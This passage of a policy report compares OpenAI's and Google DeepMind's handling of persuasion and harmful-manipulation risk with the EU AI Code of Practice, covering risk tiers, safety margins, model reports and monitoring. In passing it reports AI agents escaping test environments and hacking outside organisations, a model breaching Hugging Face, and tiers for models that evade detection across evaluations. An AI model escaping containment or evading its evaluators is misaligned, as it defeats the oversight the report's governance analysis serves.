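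The estimate of 5 is below the tier, but Measure 4.1 requires a safety margin that allows for uncertainty. For example, the testers may not have brought out the model's full abilities, the model may improve later, or users may get around its safeguards. The company's rule is to add 2 points to the upper end of the interval. This gives 7 + 2 = 9, so the company treats the tier as reached.

The Code requires a margin that is appropriate for the risk but does not prescribe this formula. If the company had added the 2 points to its central estimate, the result would have been 7 and the model would have stayed below the tier. The company should therefore fix the formula before it sees any results. Using the upper end of the interval gives it a reason to measure more precisely. With nine times as many participants, the interval would shrink to roughly 4.3 to 5.7 and the result would be 7.7, just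 below the tier.

The company must also justify the figure of 8 points. If 5% of voters talk to the chatbot and it shifts their choices by 8 points, the overall result moves by 0.4 points, which would decide only a very close referendum. If 40% of voters talk to it, the result moves by 3.2 points. Whether the tier is cautious enough therefore depends on how many people use the model. Since the model has reached the 8-point tier, the company also needs to define a higher one if it hasn't already.

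### Safeguards and the Model Report

Under Measure 4.2, a company may still release a model that has reached a tier, but only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess the risk again. Measure 5.1 largely lets the company choose its safeguards, but they must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

METR suggests several safeguards against manipulation, including conversation monitoring, filters, and cooperation with social media platforms that use the model. Filters may work less well against manipulation than against weapons, because an ordinary campaign could also request a message to undecided voters. In the referendum scenario, the company might do better to check who is buying large-scale access.

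The company must give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days late. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable, describe the safety margin, and name foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the invented company had tested only text, launching a voice mode might be one such condition. The report must also contain the relevant evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so officials can read some of the conversations themselves.

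Signatories must usually update the report at least every six months for their most capable models. They have to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may see much less than the full report.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, without distinguishing signatories from other companies. This suggests that the Commission would disagree if Meta argued that manipulation is not a systemic risk of its models, although a press release does not determine what the law requires.

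The Office also discusses the Code with signatories in a taskforce. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce considered how information about the real-world use and behaviour of models could support monitoring and risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. Such information would be especially useful for assessing manipulation, because short experiments can't show how a chatbot affects people who use it for months.

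The reported EU inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic concern AI agents that escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations, not the manipulation of people. Euronews first reported the story in October (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Stanciuc wrote on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). At that point the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

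The inquiries could still affect how companies assess manipulation. Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of model use, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). External evaluation and monitoring are also part of the Code's procedure for harmful manipulation, so if the Office finds a company lacking in either, the company would probably have to improve its work on that risk too.

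## How OpenAI's treatment of persuasion compares with the Code

OpenAI has signed the Code, so it must assess its most advanced models for harmful manipulation and define risk tiers for it. In April 2025, OpenAI removed the risk levels for persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, its own policy on severe risks. In May 2026, it published the Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with the Code and with California's frontier AI law. The new framework covers harmful manipulation but sets no risk tiers for it.

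### The persuasion levels of 2023 and their removal

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion by humans is rare because it takes a lot of effort, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could produce any content up to its own level of skill at almost no cost. The framework therefore rated models by the human persuasion they could match:

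- **Low:** a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** typical human-written content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person.
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
- **Critical:** content strong enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest. OpenAI wrote that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation states.

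Under these levels, OpenAI could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was Medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was High or lower. But OpenAI called the thresholds speculative, and it is hard to see what experiment would show that a model matches a country-wide change agent.

OpenAI replaced this version on 15 April 2025. The new *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A second list, of "research categories", covers capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to this list but left persuasion off it. Parts of the old persuasion category survive under other names. Deceiving human overseers now belongs to a research category called "undermining safeguards", and social engineering (tricking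 people into giving access or information) appears under "long-range autonomy". The framework no longer covers a model's ability to change what the public believes.

OpenAI gave two reasons. It said that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria of the framework, which deals only with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It also argued that many of these risks need solutions at a "systemic or societal level", such as laws on labelling the origin of AI content.

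OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three replacements: the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including influence operations. All three address what models and users do, but unlike the High level, none sets a threshold of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold back a model.

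OpenAI has since started rewriting the framework, but for other reasons. In summer 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, and OpenAI found signs that another model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new work on monitoring, alignment and security, and does not mention persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the April 2025 version, and no newer one seems to have appeared by early December.

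### Why persuasion fails one list of criteria and passes the other

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria below. OpenAI has not said which criteria persuasion fails, so the last column gives this report's own assessment.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Probably: a model could help incite mass violence or mislead a leader in a crisis |
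| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful: experiments measure changed opinions and choices, not violence or wars |
| Severe | A plausible scenario with harm above OpenAI's threshold | Only in extreme cases: a distorted election does not count by itself |
| Net new | An outcome that tools from 2021 could not produce at that scale or cost, or for that kind of actor | Partly: propaganda is old, but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are new |
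| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Sometimes: opinions can shift back, but nobody can undo a war |

OpenAI cites its definition of severe harm when explaining why it removed persuasion, so severity was probably the main obstacle to keeping it. But that definition had hardly changed since 2023, when it already covered risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or the severe harm or death of "many individuals", and persuasion was still included. The main change was that a risk now had to pass five explicit tests.

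The Code's criteria are easier for persuasion to meet than OpenAI's. In Appendix 1.2, Samwald and colleagues take the three essential characteristics of a systemic risk from the definition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act. Persuasion easily meets the requirement of significant impact on the EU market, because harm to fundamental rights or society counts even if nobody dies. Persuasion can also spread at scale along the value chain, since a persuasive model can make every product built on it more persuasive.

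The risk is harder to tie specifically to high-impact capabilities, because experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may persuade people about as well as the largest ones. But as a signatory of the Code, OpenAI can't use this argument to avoid the assessment.

The appendix also lists six contributing characteristics, which inform the assessment but are not conditions. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it:

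- grows with the model's capabilities;
- grows with its reach;
- can materialise quickly;
- can trigger other risks;
- is difficult or impossible to reverse;
- allows a few people or events to cause disproportionate harm.

Persuasion fits the second and the last of these best. A chatbot with 100 million users can mislead more people than one with 10,000, and a small team can use a single model to write to millions of voters. Persuasion may also trigger other risks, for example if a model talks an employee into revealing a password. The evidence on capabilities is mixed, and speed and reversibility depend on the case. A false story the night before an election can do damage within hours, while a campaign to weaken trust in the courts might take years.

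OpenAI does not strictly require harm to be irreversible, because harm that people feel immediately also passes its fifth test. In the Code, speed and irreversibility are only contributing characteristics. A manipulation campaign that works slowly and has reversible effects would therefore fail OpenAI's test but could still be a systemic risk under the Code.

### The Frontier Governance Framework, point by point

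In its second document, published on 28 May 2026, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties (OpenAI, 2026). This helps explain the gap on manipulation. The upper two tiers for cyber offence and for CBRN weapons closely follow the framework's High and Critical thresholds, but the framework no longer had any thresholds for manipulation that OpenAI could reuse.

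The table compares OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* with the Code's main requirements for harmful manipulation.

| The Code requires | What OpenAI's document contains | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the risk (Measure 2.1) | Names harmful manipulation, with a narrower definition | Mostly met |
| State-of-the-art model evaluations (Measure 3.2) | Describes no test for manipulation and prefers monitoring after release | Not shown |
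| An estimate of probability and severity (Measure 3.4) | Gives estimates as current practice only for the other three risks | Not met |
| Monitoring after release (Measure 3.5) | Makes monitoring the main safeguard, but promises outside evaluators no free access | Partly shown |
| Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached (Measure 4.1) | Has a heading for manipulation but no tiers | Not met in the public text |

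OpenAI's definition focuses on influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. It leaves out high-stakes decision-makers, multi-turn conversations, and influence that people can't detect. It mentions distorted behaviour but not distorted beliefs, although its reference to "public opinion" partly covers them. An official's AI assistant that secretly favours a rival state would be a clear case under the Code, but it does not resemble any of OpenAI's examples.

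The conflict with the Code is clearest on Measure 3.4, on risk estimation. OpenAI writes that it currently estimates the probability and severity of CBRN, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and that it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation. The Code has no exception for approaches at an early stage, but it does not require a precise forecast either. A reasoned rating of "moderate" could be enough, so OpenAI could meet the requirement even if it believes that nobody can measure the risk exactly.

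OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach as exploratory because manipulation is a new area of systemic risk. But it also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, and it still wrote three. A model reaches the second, for example, if it performs about as well as an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. OpenAI could have written provisional tiers for manipulation too, perhaps starting from its 2023 levels. The old Medium level would be fairly easy to test by comparing how much a model and typical human writers change people's views.

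The missing tiers also affect how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. OpenAI says it reviews the tiers for each category when it considers whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has no tiers for manipulation and no estimate to compare with them, so the document does not explain how OpenAI decides whether this risk is acceptable.

OpenAI could find some support in the Code's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide its interpretation. According to Samwald and colleagues, the effort companies put into assessing a risk should be proportionate to it, and alternative methods deserve recognition if a company can demonstrate equal or better safety. OpenAI might argue that monitoring is such a method, but it would have to show that monitoring is at least as safe, which is difficult without an estimate of the risk. Under another recital, precaution is particularly important where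 scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment. The newness of manipulation research is therefore a reason to be more careful, and does not excuse a company from assessing the risk.

The Frontier Governance Framework is only a public summary of the framework that OpenAI keeps for the Code. OpenAI must give the AI Office the full, unredacted version, which may contain tiers or tests that the summary omits. The full version is less likely to contain estimates for manipulation, because OpenAI lists the risks for which it currently makes estimates and manipulation is not among them. On the public evidence, OpenAI falls short of Measure 3.4 and probably of Measure 4.1, unless its practice has changed since May.

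### Google DeepMind's capability level

Google, another signatory, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025), five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Google lists it as a "critical capability level", a threshold for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the level if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with additional "expected harm at severe scale".

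This is much closer to what the Code requires, because it defines a level of capability that a model either has or has not reached. It also covers influence over the course of a conversation, which OpenAI's definition omits. But it does not specify how large a change must be to count as "substantial", or how many people must be harmed for the scale to count as "severe". To make the level measurable, as Measure 4.1 requires, Google DeepMind would need to define it by particular results in experiments such as its nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro.

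### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

One argument for OpenAI's approach is that the tests are weak. An anonymous AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that persuasion is difficult to evaluate before release and that it seemed reasonable to deal with malicious uses through OpenAI's terms of service. The Gemini studies support the claim that evaluation is difficult. Their results varied with the subject, the country and the control group, and none measured the effects of a real campaign using a model for months.

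OpenAI's investigations also suggest that the success of an influence operation depends on much more than how persuasive the model is. In October 2026 the company said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian campaigns, according to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators ran a research centre in Latin America as a front, apparently staffed by locals who did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names. The Iranian operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

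A persuasion test would have revealed little about either operation. The Russian campaign relied on forged documents and a credible-looking institution, while the Iranian campaign relied on editors who accepted articles from invented people. Investigators could find these methods only by examining accounts and tracing the material across the internet. If older or smaller models can write the same articles, withholding a new model would have prevented little harm.

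OpenAI also has a reasonable argument for setting a high bar for severe harm, which is that the worst risks should get the most attention. Few people would consider a misleading opinion piece as serious as a biological weapon. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning apply to all its models, including those that would never reach a persuasion threshold.

But the same operations show that monitoring's main weakness is that it starts after release. Some of the Russian claims had already spread far enough to draw official denials. Banning the accounts stops further use of ChatGPT, but doesn't undo any influence the claims have already had on readers. Published reports also describe only the campaigns a company has caught, so they can't show how many it has missed.

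Monitoring works even less well when the developer can't see how people use its model. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer has no accounts to watch or ban. Even on its own service, a developer may miss influence on a single minister, because one conversation lacks the repetitive pattern of a campaign. People are also unlikely to report influence they can't detect.

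A threshold also commits a company to act before anything has gone wrong. According to OpenAI, once it determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it required its strictest security for work involving the model, and a significant number of tasks stayed on hold until they met the new standard. No comparable rule would apply if a new model turned out to be extraordinarily persuasive. The old Critical level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and neither terms of service nor laws on labelling AI content would give much protection against such a model.

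Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated content, told Fortune that downgrading deception "strikes me as a mistake" because language models are becoming more persuasive. He also wondered whether OpenAI was simply pursuing revenue, but offered no evidence. His first objection is stronger. Even if today's models are no more dangerous than a good campaign team, a company that has stopped measuring persuasion may not notice when that changes.

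The arguments for monitoring are good, and the Code already requires it, but they are weaker as reasons not to test. A test that predicts real influence poorly can still show that a new model is far more persuasive than the last one, and the Code's safety margin is meant to cover such uncertainty. OpenAI's claim that most manipulation falls below its own threshold for severe harm is stronger, but the Code does not use that threshold. To comply, OpenAI could keep monitoring as its main safeguard and add a provisional tier, an experiment with real people, and a reasoned estimate of the risk.
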